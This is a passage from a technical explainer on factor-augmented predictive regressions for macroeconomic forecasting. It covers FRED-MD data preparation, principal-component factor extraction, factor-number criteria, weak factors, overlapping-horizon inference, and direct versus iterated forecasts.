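# Factor-augmented predictive regressions for macroeconomic forecasting

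## Forecasting with many economic series and few observations

A factor-augmented predictive regression is a method for forecasting one economic series, such as inflation or industrial production, from a large collection of other series. The forecaster condenses the collection into a few summary series, called factors, then regresses the future value of the target series on those factors and on the target's own recent values. Some versions also include a few individual series as predictors. Economists also call the result a diffusion-index forecast, a name that dates from mid-twentieth-century business-cycle research.

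The panel is the table of predictors, with N series observed over T periods, usually months. The target, y, is the series to forecast. The horizon, h, is the number of periods between making the forecast and the period being forecast, so a forecast made in month t with a horizon of 12 is for month t+12. A lag is an earlier value of a series, used as a predictor, and own lags are lags of the target.

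The most obvious approach is to put every series in the panel into one regression and estimate it by least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. The result depends on how the number of slope coefficients, K, compares with the number of rows of data, R. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo, 2026) explains that least squares has a unique solution when K is smaller than R, provided no predictor merely duplicates others. When K equals R, the regression fits every past observation exactly, including the noise. When K exceeds R, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly, and least squares provides no way to choose among them.

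Estimation error makes forecasts worse well before the number of predictors, K, reaches the number of observations, R. If the predictors are normally distributed and the observations are independent, errors in the estimated coefficients add σ²K/(R−K−1) to the expected squared forecast error, where σ² is the variance of the part of the target that the predictors cannot explain. With 400 months of data, this addition is about 1 percent of σ² for 5 predictors, 43 percent for 120, and roughly 300 percent for 300. Real macroeconomic data satisfy neither assumption, so these figures are only a guide. Still, a regression on 120 series has to explain a good deal more of the target than a regression on 5 to forecast as accurately.

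Including lags increases the number of predictors relative to observations. In *Variable Selection in Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors*, Wang, Zhu and Yu (2020) used the current value and five lags of each of 128 monthly series, which gave them 768 candidate predictors, more than the number of months in their sample.

One response is to pick a few good predictors and discard the rest. Stock and Watson (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, point out that the forecast then depends heavily on the choice. Economists often predict inflation from the strength of the real economy, but they can measure that strength by unemployment, capacity utilisation or the gap between actual and potential output, and it is not obvious which is best. Stock and Watson instead pool all the candidates. They suppose that a few unobserved, or latent, factors move many of the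 series together. A series' loading on a factor is the strength of its response to that factor, and its idiosyncratic component is the part that the factors leave unexplained. Averaging over many series largely cancels the idiosyncratic components. The usual estimates of the factors are principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the series that capture most of the panel's variance.

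### Where the idea came from

The premise that many series share a few movements is much older than factor-augmented regression. In *Working Plans*, the opening chapter of *Measuring Business Cycles*, Burns and Mitchell (1946) defined a cycle as beginning with "expansions occurring at about the same time in many economic activities", followed by similarly general contractions. They treated this as a claim to check against records of individual activities. *New Facts on Business Cycles* (Burns, 1969), an essay that dates from 1950, reports one such check on over 600 American series from 1919 to 1939. For each month, Burns calculated the percentage of series in a cyclical expansion. This was the original diffusion index, a measure of how widely an expansion has spread. It never reached 0 or 100, so some activities were always shrinking while others grew. But when Burns cumulated the monthly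 excess of expanding over contracting series, the running total traced five clear cycles, and its turning points nearly matched the business-cycle dates the National Bureau of Economic Research had already chosen.

An index of this kind counts how many series rise or fall but ignores the size of the changes. In 1977, Sims and Sargent (in *Business Cycle Modeling Without Pretending to Have Too Much A Priori Economic Theory*) and, separately, John Geweke formally modeled common movement. They extended classical factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many variables by a few unobserved ones, to series that evolve over time. Most applications in the following years used only a few series, usually to describe how they move together.

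Stock and Watson applied the approach to forecasting with large panels, first in a 1998 working paper and then in two 2002 articles. The theoretical article, *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, shows that as N and T both grow, the forecast from estimated factors approaches the forecast one would make knowing the true factors and coefficients, regardless of which grows faster. Having many series, which makes least squares forecasts poor, therefore helps with this method. The applied article tested the method on 215 monthly US series and borrowed the term "diffusion indexes" for the estimated factors.

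### Preparing the series

Most economic series grow over time, and two series that both trend upward correlate strongly whether or not one helps to predict the other. The theory behind the factor estimates also requires stationary series, roughly those whose average and variability do not drift. So the forecaster first transforms each series.

Industrial production, an index of the output of factories, mines and utilities, gets the standard treatment. If IP(t) is the index in month t, the target at horizon h is

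y(t+h) = (1200/h) ln(IP(t+h)/IP(t))

The logarithm of the ratio is approximately the proportional growth over h months. Multiplying by 100 converts it to a percentage, and multiplying by 12/h converts it to an annual rate, so forecasts at different horizons are in the same units. If the index rises from 100 to 102 in six months, the formula gives 200 × ln(1.02), or 3.96 percent a year. Despite the shared notation, y(t+h) on the left-hand side of a forecasting regression is growth over the next h months, whereas y(t) and its lags on the right are one-month growth rates, 1200 ln(IP(t)/IP(t−1)) and so on.

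Price series often need differencing twice, because inflation itself can drift for years. For the consumer price index, Stock and Watson forecast average inflation over the next h months minus inflation in the latest month. Differencing twice was a matter of judgement, since they thought differencing once was also adequate, particularly for the early part of their sample, and in earlier work had found little difference between forecasts made the two ways.

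The transformed series still have very different variances, and principal components give most weight to the series with the largest variance, so a series could dominate the factors simply because of its units. Forecasters therefore standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. To screen for strikes and coding errors, Stock and Watson also treated as missing any value more than ten interquartile ranges from the median (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data).

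### FRED-MD

Most recent studies of these regressions use FRED-MD, a free monthly US database that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps up to date. McCracken and Ng (2015), in *FRED-MD*, explain why it was needed. Researchers had been buying their series from a commercial supplier whose licence prohibited redistribution, while journals increasingly wanted authors to post their data. Statistical agencies also keep redefining and discontinuing series. Splicing old and new versions takes judgement, so two researchers who started from the same raw data could end up with different panels. The bank's data staff now handle these changes for FRED-MD users.

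The first version had 134 series starting in January 1959, with coverage close to that of Stock and Watson's panels. The St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD* records one later addition, a measure of stock-market volatility, and nine net removals, seven of them survey series that the Institute for Supply Management asked the bank to take out in 2016. That leaves 126. The April 2026 file held 807 months, up to March 2026, according to macroforecast's *FRED-MD*, the documentation of a forecasting software package. It also lists the transformation that the database recommends for each series:

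| Group | Series | Most common transformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output and income | 16 | Change in logarithm (15) |
| Labour market | 31 | Change in logarithm (21) |
| Housing | 10 | Logarithm (10) |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 10 | Change in logarithm (8) |
| Money and credit | 13 | Change in the change in logarithm (10) |
| Interest and exchange rates | 22 | Simple change (9) |
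| Prices | 20 | Change in the change in logarithm (20) |
| Stock market | 4 | Change in logarithm (2) |

The panel has missing values. New orders for consumer goods, for instance, start only in 1992, and the trade-weighted dollar index in 1973. Some researchers fill the gaps with estimates and others drop the incomplete series, so the number of predictors differs slightly between studies. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026), which includes an application to US inflation, drops five series to get complete data for the 792 months from January 1960 to December 2025. Carriero and colleagues count 127 raw series in the February 2026 file and typically use about 120 after cleaning.

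### The regression in full

In words, the target h months ahead equals a constant, plus weighted sums of the current and recent values of the target, of the factors and of some individual panel series, plus an error. In symbols:

y(t+h) = a + Σᵢ bᵢ y(t−i) + Σⱼ Σᵢ cⱼᵢ fⱼ(t−i) + Σₛ Σᵢ dₛᵢ xₛ(t−i) + e(t+h)

Here fⱼ is the j-th of k estimated factors, xₛ is an individual series from the panel, and a, b, c and d are the coefficients to estimate. In every sum, i starts at 0, the current month, and runs to p−1 for the target, m−1 for each factor and q−1 for each individual predictor, so the regression uses p, m and q monthly values of each, respectively. If m is 1, the regression uses only the current value of each factor, and if p is 0, it omits the target's current and past values. Each forecast horizon has its own coefficients, so a forecaster who wants 6-month and 12-month forecasts estimates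 two regressions.

Few studies use every term in the regression. In their applied article, Stock and Watson forecast with factors and, in most versions, own lags, but no individual predictors. In their theoretical article, the regression can include other observed variables alongside the factors, so individual predictors can be added. Wang and colleagues compare a factor regression with one that has no factors and whose predictors are selected from the 768 dated values.

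### Benchmark and test

The usual benchmark is an autoregression, which omits the factors and individual predictors and forecasts the target from its own past. Many economic series are persistent, so their recent values already contain much of the information in the panel, and a factor forecast is useful only if it adds to that. Stock and Watson chose the number of lags, p, from 0 to 6 using the BIC, an information criterion that adds a penalty for each coefficient to a measure of in-sample error. Other studies fix p at 1.

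Researchers compare the two with a simulated out-of-sample test rather than by in-sample fit, which an extra predictor can never worsen. Stock and Watson began in January 1970. Using only observations up to that month, they screened and standardised the data, estimated the factors, chose the lag lengths, ran the regression and made a forecast. They repeated all these steps for each following month, ending with the forecast whose outcome fell in December 1998.

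Data are scarcest at the start of such a test. A regression at the 12-month horizon can use a row only once the outcome twelve months later is known. In January 1970 that left 109 rows, from January 1960 to January 1969, fewer than even the number of series with complete records, which was 149. For the last 12-month forecast there were 444 rows. Carriero and colleagues instead estimate on a rolling window of 120 months, which drops old data that may describe a different economy but keeps the number of rows small throughout.

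The researcher then divides each method's average squared forecast error by the benchmark's. The result is the relative mean squared error. A value of 1 means a tie with the benchmark, and lower is better. In Stock and Watson's test, a forecast of 12-month industrial production growth from a list of well-known leading indicators scored 0.86, meaning its average squared error was 14 percent below the autoregression's. Carriero and colleagues, among others, report the ratio of root mean squared errors, which is the square root of this number and makes improvements look smaller. The same forecast would score 0.93 on that measure.

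These ratios are imprecise. The 0.86 has a standard error of 0.27, so the leading indicators may not have improved the forecasts at all. The test used 336 monthly forecasts at the 12-month horizon, but consecutive forecasts share eleven of their twelve months, and together they cover only 28 years.

Hindsight can also bias forecast comparisons. Stock and Watson thought their leading-indicator benchmark looked better than it should have, because economists had chosen those indicators for their forecasting performance over the previous two decades, much of it inside the test period. Agencies also revise their figures, sometimes for years, and Stock and Watson used the revised figures available in May 1999, which no forecaster in 1970 could have seen. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite evidence that revisions to GDP growth average more than one percentage point in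 absolute value, at an annual rate. They also cite a study of bond returns in which macroeconomic variables lost much of their predictive power when the researchers switched from revised data to the original releases. For tests that start late enough, researchers can limit each simulated forecast to the data available at the time by using the monthly snapshots of the panel on the St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page, which go back to August 1999.

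## Extracting factors from a large panel

To turn a panel into factor series, forecasters rely on a model of how the series move together:

X(t) = ΛF(t) + e(t)

The factor model is X(t) = ΛF(t) + e(t), where X(t) is the column of all N standardised series in month t. F(t) holds the values of the r latent factors in that month, where r is much smaller than N. Λ is the matrix of loadings, with a row for each series and a column for each factor. ΛF(t) is the common component, and e(t) holds the N idiosyncratic components. With two factors, the model for series i is xᵢ(t) = λᵢ₁f₁(t) + λᵢ₂f₂(t) + eᵢ(t). The forecaster observes only X(t) and has to estimate Λ, F(t) and e(t).

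The model is static, meaning that each series responds only to the factors of the same month. It can still capture lagged effects, because F(t) can include lagged factors as additional factors.

Classical factor analysis also assumed that the idiosyncratic components of different series were uncorrelated. Macroeconomic data rarely fit that assumption. Stock and Watson give the example of alternative measures of the money supply, which may remain correlated even after removing the common factors. They therefore use an approximate factor model, which Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild introduced in 1983 to study asset prices. This model allows some correlation between idiosyncratic components, as long as it is weak enough to average out over a large panel.

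### Principal components, step by step

Suppose the panel has just three series: growth in factory output, growth in employment, and housing starts. The forecaster first standardises them, then forms their covariance matrix. For standardised series this is simply the table of correlations. Suppose it is:

| | Output | Employment | Housing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Employment | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
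| Housing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The next step is to find the leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix S is a set of weights v that S only rescales, so that Sv = μv, where the number μ is the eigenvalue. Among all weights whose squares sum to 1, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue maximizes the variance of the weighted sum of the series, and that variance equals the eigenvalue.

In the example, the leading weights are in the ratio 3:3:2. Multiplying the first row of the matrix by these weights gives 1×3 + 0.7×3 + 0.3×2 = 5.7, which is 1.9 times 3, and the other rows also give 1.9 times their weight. Rescaled so that their squares sum to 1, the weights are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.43. The three series have a total variance of 3, so the first component, with an eigenvalue of 1.9, captures 1.9/3, or 63 percent. The second eigenvector, with weights in the ratio 1:1:−3 and an eigenvalue of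 0.8, contrasts housing with the other two series. The third contrasts output with employment and has an eigenvalue of 0.3.

Finally, the forecaster computes the factor for each month. If output is one standard deviation above its mean, employment half a standard deviation above and housing half a standard deviation below, the first component is 0.64×1 + 0.64×0.5 − 0.43×0.5, or about 0.75. Dividing the component by √1.9 gives a factor with a variance of 1, and its value for this month is 0.54. On that scale the loadings are 0.88 for output and employment and 0.59 for housing. Their squares show that the factor explains 78 percent of the variance of output and of employment, but only 35 percent for housing.

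The procedure is the same for 126 series. Stock and Watson note that when a panel has more series than months, using a T×T matrix is quicker than using the N×N one, and the resulting factors are equivalent for forecasting.

Principal components are also a least-squares estimate, since they minimise the average squared gap between the panel and ΛF(t) over all series and months. If the forecaster knew the loadings, a regression across the N series in a given month would estimate that month's factors. If the forecaster knew the factors, a regression over the T months would estimate the loadings of each series. The first regression needs many series and the second needs many months. Principal components estimate the factors and loadings together, so the theory requires both N and T to be large.

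### Why idiosyncratic noise cancels

*Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?* (Boivin and Ng, 2003) shows that in the simplest case, with one factor and identical loadings, the estimated factor in month t is the true factor plus the average of the N idiosyncratic components. If these components are independent and each has variance σₑ², their average has variance σₑ²/N. For example, if the factor and the idiosyncratic components all have a variance of 1, half the variance of any single series is noise, but the average of 100 series measures the factor with an error variance of 0.01.

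When loadings differ, principal components give more weight to the series that respond more strongly to the factors. The errors still cancel if many series have substantial weight and their idiosyncratic components are not too correlated.

### Rotation

The data do not identify the factors uniquely. For any invertible r×r matrix R, the loadings ΛR and the factors R⁻¹F(t) produce the same common component as Λ and F(t). One economist could describe a panel with a "real activity" factor and an "inflation" factor, another could use the sum and the difference of the two, and both descriptions would fit equally well however much data they had. Econometricians call this freedom rotation, although R can also stretch the factors. Principal components analysis picks one version by requiring uncorrelated factors with unit variance and orthogonal columns of loadings, which leaves only the signs arbitrary.

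The choice of rotation does not affect the forecast if the regression includes all the factors and the forecaster estimates it by least squares. Suppose the forecast includes c₁f₁ + c₂f₂. Written in terms of the sum and difference of the factors, this is ½(c₁+c₂)(f₁+f₂) + ½(c₁−c₂)(f₁−f₂), which has different coefficients but the same value. Rotation does matter if the forecaster keeps only some of the factors or shrinks their coefficients.

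Rotating the components can also make them easier to interpret. In the Korean panel from *A Korean Macroeconomic Database for Data-Rich Policy Analysis and U.S.–Korea Dependence* (2025), industrial-production series load with the same sign on both of the first two components, while interest rates and term spreads load with opposite signs. Each component therefore mixes the two groups. Adding the components emphasises production, and subtracting them emphasises interest rates. The paper rotates the two components to separate the groups, which leaves the variance the components jointly explain unchanged.

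In most theory, the estimated factors approach some rotation of the true factors, but the formula for that rotation contains the estimates themselves. Jiang, Uematsu and Yamagata (2026), in *Revisiting Asymptotic Theory for Principal Component Estimators of Approximate Factor Models*, remove this circularity. They rotate any version of the true factors to satisfy the same conditions as principal components, and show that the resulting factors are always the same apart from their signs. The third principal component, for instance, therefore estimates a definite quantity. But that quantity need not have an economic meaning, so testing its coefficient in a forecasting regression does not test whether, say, monetary conditions predict the target.

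### How many factors

Adding a principal component always improves the fit to the panel, so fit alone cannot determine r. Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, propose several information criteria that penalise each extra factor. One of them is

ICp2(r) = ln V(r) + r × ((N+T)/(NT)) × ln(min(N, T))

V(r) is the average squared residual, over all series and months, after removing r principal components. The forecaster calculates the criterion for each r from 0 to a chosen maximum and picks the r that minimizes it.

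For a panel of 126 series and 800 months, the penalty is 0.044 per factor, so another factor has to reduce the unexplained variance by at least 4.3 percent. If the factors so far leave 70 percent of the panel's variance unexplained, the next one must explain about 3 percent of the total, equal to the entire variance of nearly four series. A factor that drives only two or three series would not be selected, even if it explained all of their variance.

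The standard AIC and BIC penalties do not work for choosing the number of factors because they depend on only one dimension of the panel. If the factors were observable, the BIC's penalty of ln(T)/T would be adequate. But the forecaster has to estimate them, which spuriously improves the fit by an amount of order 1/min(N, T). Bai and Ng show that the penalty must shrink toward zero as the panel grows, but more slowly than 1/min(N, T). They tested their criteria on 1,000 simulated panels of 60 series and 500 periods, each with three factors, and allowed up to eight. Their ICp2 criterion chose three on average. The AIC and BIC with penalties based on T both averaged eight, the maximum.

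The criteria were generally accurate when both N and T were at least 40, but the factors in these simulations explained half of the panel's variance. Real panels can be much noisier; the four factors in the Korean panel explain 29.58 percent. When Bai and Ng made the idiosyncratic variance twice as large as the common variance, their logarithmic criteria gave too few factors in panels where the smaller dimension was under 60. Alessi, Barigozzi and Capasso (2010), in *Improved penalization for determining the number of factors in approximate factor models*, multiply the penalty by a tuned constant and find this more reliable in simulations, particularly when the idiosyncratic components are large. The Korean study instead uses criteria by Seung Ahn and Alex Horenstein, one of which is based on the largest proportional drop between consecutive eigenvalues.

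Different criteria can select different numbers of factors from the same data. In a stock-return example in *How weak are weak factors?* (2025), ICp2 selects only the market factor, while ICp1, which has a slightly smaller penalty, selects two factors. The paper concludes that both criteria miss weaker factors that carry information.

Choosing too few factors usually does more harm than choosing too many. In one set of Boivin and Ng's simulations, using too few factors made the estimates and forecasts much worse, whereas using one too many had little effect. These criteria all estimate how many factors the panel has, but a factor can affect much of the panel without helping to predict the target. How many to use in the forecasting regression is therefore a separate choice.

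### Filling in missing values

The calculation above needs a complete table. To use incomplete series, forecasters commonly apply an iterative procedure based on the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between filling the gaps and re-estimating the model:

1. Standardise each series using its available values and fill each gap with zero, the series' mean.
2. Estimate the factors and loadings by principal components.
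3. Replace each filled-in value with the model's estimate of the common component, the sum of the series' loadings times that month's factors.
4. Restandardise the series and repeat from step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

In the three-series example, suppose housing starts are missing in a month when output is 1 and employment is 0.5. If the sample is long, one gap barely affects the loadings, so the forecaster can treat them as fixed. Filling the gap with zero gives a first component of 0.96 and a housing estimate of 0.43 × 0.96, or 0.41. Filling it with 0.41 instead gives an estimate of 0.48, and repeating the step gives 0.497 and eventually 0.5. Fitting the factor to output and employment alone and multiplying by the housing loading would give the same value. The filled-in number therefore adds no information about that month, but it lets the forecaster use the housing data from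 the other months.

The procedure depends on the number of factors, and it assumes that a series would have had the same loadings in the months when it is missing. This assumption is mild when only a few recent values await publication. But new orders for consumer goods start in 1992 in FRED-MD, so filling in the 1960s means applying loadings from recent decades. The filled-in values also have no idiosyncratic component, so they are smoother than real data.

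The loadings of complete series can change too. Stock and Watson prove that the factor estimates still approach the true factors if the loadings drift slowly and mostly independently across series. Their result does not cover a break that shifts the loadings of many series at once.

### When more series make the factors worse

The σₑ²/N formula assumes independent noise of equal size, so using every available series does not always reduce the error in the factor. Boivin and Ng point out that if a researcher accidentally includes every series twice, N doubles but the error stays the same. Duplicating series unevenly increases the error. A plain average of ten independent series has an error variance of σₑ²/10. Adding ten copies of one of them gives that series' noise a weight of 11/20 and raises the error variance to 0.325σₑ², more than three times as much. Principal components would increase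 the error further because they give more weight to groups of series that move together.

Macroeconomic panels rarely contain exact duplicates, but they contain many closely related series, such as total industrial production and its manufacturing part. Of the 147 monthly US series that Boivin and Ng examined, 115 had an idiosyncratic component with a correlation above 0.5 with that of another series. The series also differed greatly in how much they had in common with the rest of the panel. Six factors explained 80 percent of the variance of a survey measure of manufacturing employment but only 8 percent for utilities' output.

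They first studied these problems in simulations. They started with 20 to 60 "clean" series, then added up to 15 noisy series, which had larger idiosyncratic variance, and up to 60 whose idiosyncratic components were correlated with those of the clean series. They varied these numbers and other features over 12,150 set-ups, simulated 1,000 panels for each, and measured how much of the variation in the true factors the estimates captured. Correlated series made the estimates worse. Noisy series helped at first, but with diminishing returns. The curve they fitted to the results peaks at about 11 noisy series and falls back to its starting level at about 22, which is an extrapolation because no simulated panel had more than 15.

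A second experiment had two factors, two targets that each depended on one factor, and no correlated noise. With 20 series for each factor, the estimates captured 94.4 percent of the variation in the factors. Enlarging the panel to 100 series raised this only to 95.5 percent, and adding 40 series of pure noise to the original 40 lowered it to 94.2 percent.

The choice of series had a much larger effect when the forecaster extracted only one factor. With the original 40 series, the error score for the target that depends on factor 1 was 0.22. When Boivin and Ng added 40 series that mainly reflected factor 2, that factor became dominant in the panel, and the score rose to 0.83. With two extracted factors, the score was 0.19 in both panels, so the extra series had changed the order of the factors without destroying any information. Boivin and Ng call this oversampling. It means that the factors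 a forecaster keeps depend partly on how many series the panel has from each category, which is an economically arbitrary feature.

They then simulated 12-month forecasts of four measures of real activity and four price indexes for 1971 to 1997, using factors from different parts of the 147-series panel. Each forecast also used four lags of the target series. One set of factors came from only the 33 series left after they dropped those whose idiosyncratic components were most correlated with those of other series. Another came from the whole panel but gave such series less weight. The table shows forecast errors relative to those of an autoregression, averaged over each group of targets.

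| Series used for the factors | Number | Real activity | Prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, equal weight | 147 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| All, less weight on series with correlated noise | 147 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Screened, using the whole sample | 33 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Screened, using only past data | 33 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Output, employment, trade and consumption | 60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Interest and exchange rates, money and prices | 46 | 0.63 | 1.05 |

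The 33 screened series matched or beat the full panel, but the screening used correlations from the whole period, which no forecaster would have known at the time. When the screening used only past data, the advantage for real activity nearly disappeared and the price forecasts were worse than those from the full panel. The result also depended on the number of factors used to calculate the idiosyncratic components. With three factors instead of six, the whole-sample screen's score for real activity was 0.94. These results are good evidence that a forecaster can drop most of a panel and do about as well, but weaker evidence that dropping series improves forecasts.

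In the last row, financial and price series alone gave the best forecasts of real activity but useless forecasts of prices. Boivin and Ng suggest that each target's own lags already contain much of the information in its category. The useful information for real activity was therefore in the financial and price series, but the leading factors of the full panel mostly reflected real activity. Boivin and Ng tried eleven ways of forming the factors on the same 27 years of data, so some of the best method's advantage is probably luck. Still, a similar imbalance is possible in FRED-MD, where 47 of the 126 series measure output, income or the labour market.

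Giving less weight to series with correlated noise is less drastic than dropping them. When Boivin and Ng forecast each of the 147 series, this reweighting beat equal weighting for about 65 percent of them.

### Weak factors

A factor that matters for the target may move only a small part of the panel. The early theory excluded this case by assuming that factors are strong, meaning that the sum of each factor's squared loadings grows in proportion to the number of series, N. A factor is weak if this sum instead grows like N^α, with α below 1. In a panel of 126 series, α would be roughly 1 for a factor that moved all of them, ½ for one that moved 11, and ⅓ for one that moved 5. These values are only a guide, because α describes what happens as a panel grows and cannot be determined this simply from a single panel.

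Weak factors appear to be common. Jiang and colleagues cite several empirical studies that cast doubt on the assumption that all factors are strong, and *How weak are weak factors?* finds one strong and two weak factors in the growth of industrial production.

Alexei Onatski showed in 2012 that principal components fail when α is 0, because the factor's total influence then stays bounded however many series one adds. Bai and Ng (2021), in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*, worked out what happens in between. They find that the average squared error of the estimated factors, after allowing for rotation, is of the order

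1/N^α + (N^(1−α)/T)²

The first term is the idiosyncratic noise that remains after averaging. For a strong factor (α = 1), it is 1/N. Ignoring constants that depend on the data, with 126 series it rises from 0.008 to 0.09 as α falls from 1 to ½. The second term is the error from estimating the weights when the factor is hard to distinguish from noise, and a longer sample reduces it.

Both terms vanish for any α above 0 if T grows fast enough relative to N^(1−α), so principal components can recover quite weak factors on average over the sample. But the theory guarantees an accurate estimate for a particular month only if α exceeds ⅓, and the usual normal approximation for the errors only if α exceeds ½. These thresholds come with further conditions on the sizes of N and T. If the factors differ in strength, the weakest one determines whether the estimates recover all of them.

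In simulations with one strong and two weak factors, Bai and Ng found that the strong factor was estimated more accurately than the weakest one. The estimated common component remained accurate because the strong factor dominated it. A model can therefore fit the panel well even when it poorly estimates a weak factor that the forecast target depends on.

The sample length matters most in panels with many series. For α = ½, the ratio N^(1−α)/T is 0.014 with 126 series and 800 months, 0.09 with the same series and a 120-month rolling window, and 0.91 with 3,000 stocks and 60 months. According to *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* (2026), the principal components may be almost unrelated to the true factors if this ratio does not shrink as the panel grows. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Eigenstructure in High-Dimensional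 Approximate Factor Models*, likewise warn that sample eigenvectors are badly distorted when a panel has many series relative to periods. They instead place prior distributions on the directions and strengths of the factors. In their simulations, this method recovered the factors more accurately than existing methods, but they describe its forecasts on real data only as competitive. *Weak Factor Analysis via Temporally Weighted PCA* (2025) keeps principal components but adds weights across time to help with both weak factors and correlated noise. Other methods use the target to decide which series should count.

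Weak factors also affect inference from the regression. The estimated coefficients still converge to the right values, up to rotation, under the same condition that sends the average factor error to zero. But Bai and Ng show that treating the estimated factors as observed gives valid standard errors only if α exceeds ½ and √T/N^α is small. With 126 series and 800 months, that ratio is 0.22 for a strong factor and 2.5 for one with α = ½. A t-statistic on a weak factor can therefore be unreliable even in a panel as large as FRED-MD.

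## The forecasting regression at a given horizon

After estimating the factors, the forecaster runs an ordinary regression of the target on predictors dated month t or earlier, then inserts the predictors' latest values into the fitted equation to get the forecast. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero and colleagues use a typical version as a benchmark. They choose up to eight factors with the ICp2 criterion, estimate them by principal components after filling gaps with the EM algorithm, and use the BIC to choose how many lags of the factors and the target to include. Their forecast is direct because the least-squares regression relates the target to today's data in one step.

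### Which months enter the regression

Suppose the panel runs from January 1986 to December 2025, so T is 480. The horizon is 12 months, and the regression uses the current value and five lags of each predictor.

| Row | Predictors dated | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First training row | January to June 1986 | Growth from June 1986 to June 1987 |
| Second training row | February to July 1986 | Growth from July 1986 to July 1987 |
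| Last training row | July to December 2024 | Growth from December 2024 to December 2025 |
| Forecast | July to December 2025 | Growth from December 2025 to December 2026 |

The number of training rows is

R = T − h − max(p, m, q) + 1 = 480 − 12 − 6 + 1 = 463

With the same data and lags, a 1-month horizon leaves 474 rows and a 24-month horizon leaves 451.

The last training row has predictors from 2024 because the outcomes for later rows are still unknown. In a simulated test, the researcher already has those outcomes and can easily include the 2025 rows by accident. The coefficients would then depend on outcomes from 2026, and the forecasts would look better than they should.

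The factor estimates use all 480 months, since extracting factors doesn't require the target. But each new month of data will change the weights slightly and may flip a factor's sign. Putting new factor values into last month's equation could give a meaningless forecast, so the forecaster has to recompute the whole history of the factors each month and rerun the regression on it.

### Overlapping targets

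Consecutive 12-month targets share eleven months, so an unexpected strike or financial panic in one of those months affects both forecast errors. Consecutive errors are therefore correlated, even if each month's surprise is unrelated to the one before.

In the simplest case, each 12-month error is the sum of twelve independent monthly surprises of equal variance. Errors one month apart share eleven of the twelve surprises, so their correlation is 11/12. The correlation is 6/12 for errors six months apart and zero for errors twelve months apart. In general, at a horizon of h months, the correlation between errors s months apart is (h−s)/h for s < h and zero otherwise. Econometricians call this pattern a moving average of order h−1. Errors are similarly correlated when the target is the value in a single month rather than growth over many months, because a surprise in a persistent series affects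 several later values.

Least squares still converges to the right coefficients, but the rows contain less information than their number suggests. The 463 rows in the example cover only 39 separate 12-month periods, and ordinary standard errors don't account for the overlap. A predictor whose correlation with its value s months earlier is 0.9ˢ is persistent, but not unusually so. With the error correlations above, the true variance of its estimated coefficient is about 8.2 times what the usual formula gives, so its t-statistic is nearly three times too large. For a predictor with no correlation over time, the usual formula is about right.

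The standard way to account for correlated errors is a formula by Whitney Newey and Kenneth West. *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* (2025) describes a newer estimator, by Dossani, that is designed for direct regressions and gives more accurate inference.

Overlap also distorts the choice of model. The AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each coefficient to allow for the noise that the coefficient has fitted, and that number assumes independent errors. A persistent predictor can fit much more of a persistent error by chance. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, therefore replace the number of coefficients in the penalty with

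trace[(Z′Z)⁻¹Z′SZ]/h

Z is the table of predictors, with one row per month. S is a square matrix with h on its diagonal, h−1 beside the diagonal, h−2 beside that, and so on down to zero. For the persistent predictor above, the formula gives 8.2, so the criterion penalizes its one coefficient about as much as eight ordinary ones. A second version of the criterion estimates the correlations with the Newey–West method instead of assuming the pattern in S.

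Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann also propose a way to use the correlations in estimation. At a 2-month horizon, they split the rows into odd and even months. Targets within each half do not overlap, so a regression on either half has uncorrelated errors but uses only half the data. They estimate the two regressions jointly as a system of seemingly unrelated regression equations (SURE), with the same coefficients in both and errors that are correlated between them. At horizon h, the system has h regressions. Maximum likelihood on this system is equivalent to maximum likelihood on all the overlapping rows with moving-average errors.

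### Direct and iterated forecasts

An iterated forecast needs no overlapping targets. The forecaster estimates a one-month-ahead model, forecasts next month, treats that forecast as data to forecast the month after, and continues for h months. The forecast of growth over the next year is then the average of the twelve monthly forecasts at annual rates. Forecasts for different horizons are also consistent with each other, because they come from one model.

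If the one-month model is right, iterating it makes better use of the data than a direct regression does. Suppose a series' value next month is 0.8 times its current value plus a surprise. The right coefficient two months ahead is then 0.8², or 0.64. The iterated method estimates 0.8 and squares it, while a direct regression estimates 0.64 from pairs of values two months apart. In large samples, the variance of the direct estimate is 14 percent higher than that of the iterated estimate at two months, and more than eleven times as high at twelve months. The difference matters most in short samples. With 120 months of data, error in the 12-month coefficient adds roughly 3.7 percent of the series' variance to the squared error of a direct forecast, but only 0.3 percent to that of an iterated one.

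If the model is wrong, iterating can compound the mistake. Suppose each value depends on the previous two, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3, but the forecaster includes only one lag. The one-month regression then gives a coefficient of 0.71, which the iterated forecast squares to get 0.51 for two months ahead. A direct two-month regression gives 0.66, the best coefficient available with one lag. The iterated forecast's mean squared error two months ahead is about 4 percent higher than the direct forecast's, and more data would not close the gap.

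Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, note that theorists had tended to favour direct forecasts because, estimation error aside, an autoregression with too few lags can never do worse in its direct form than in its iterated form, and few economists believe that a short autoregression is exactly right.

Factors complicate the iterated method, because forecasting the target two or more months ahead requires a forecast of the factors. With one factor, and leaving out constants, the model might be

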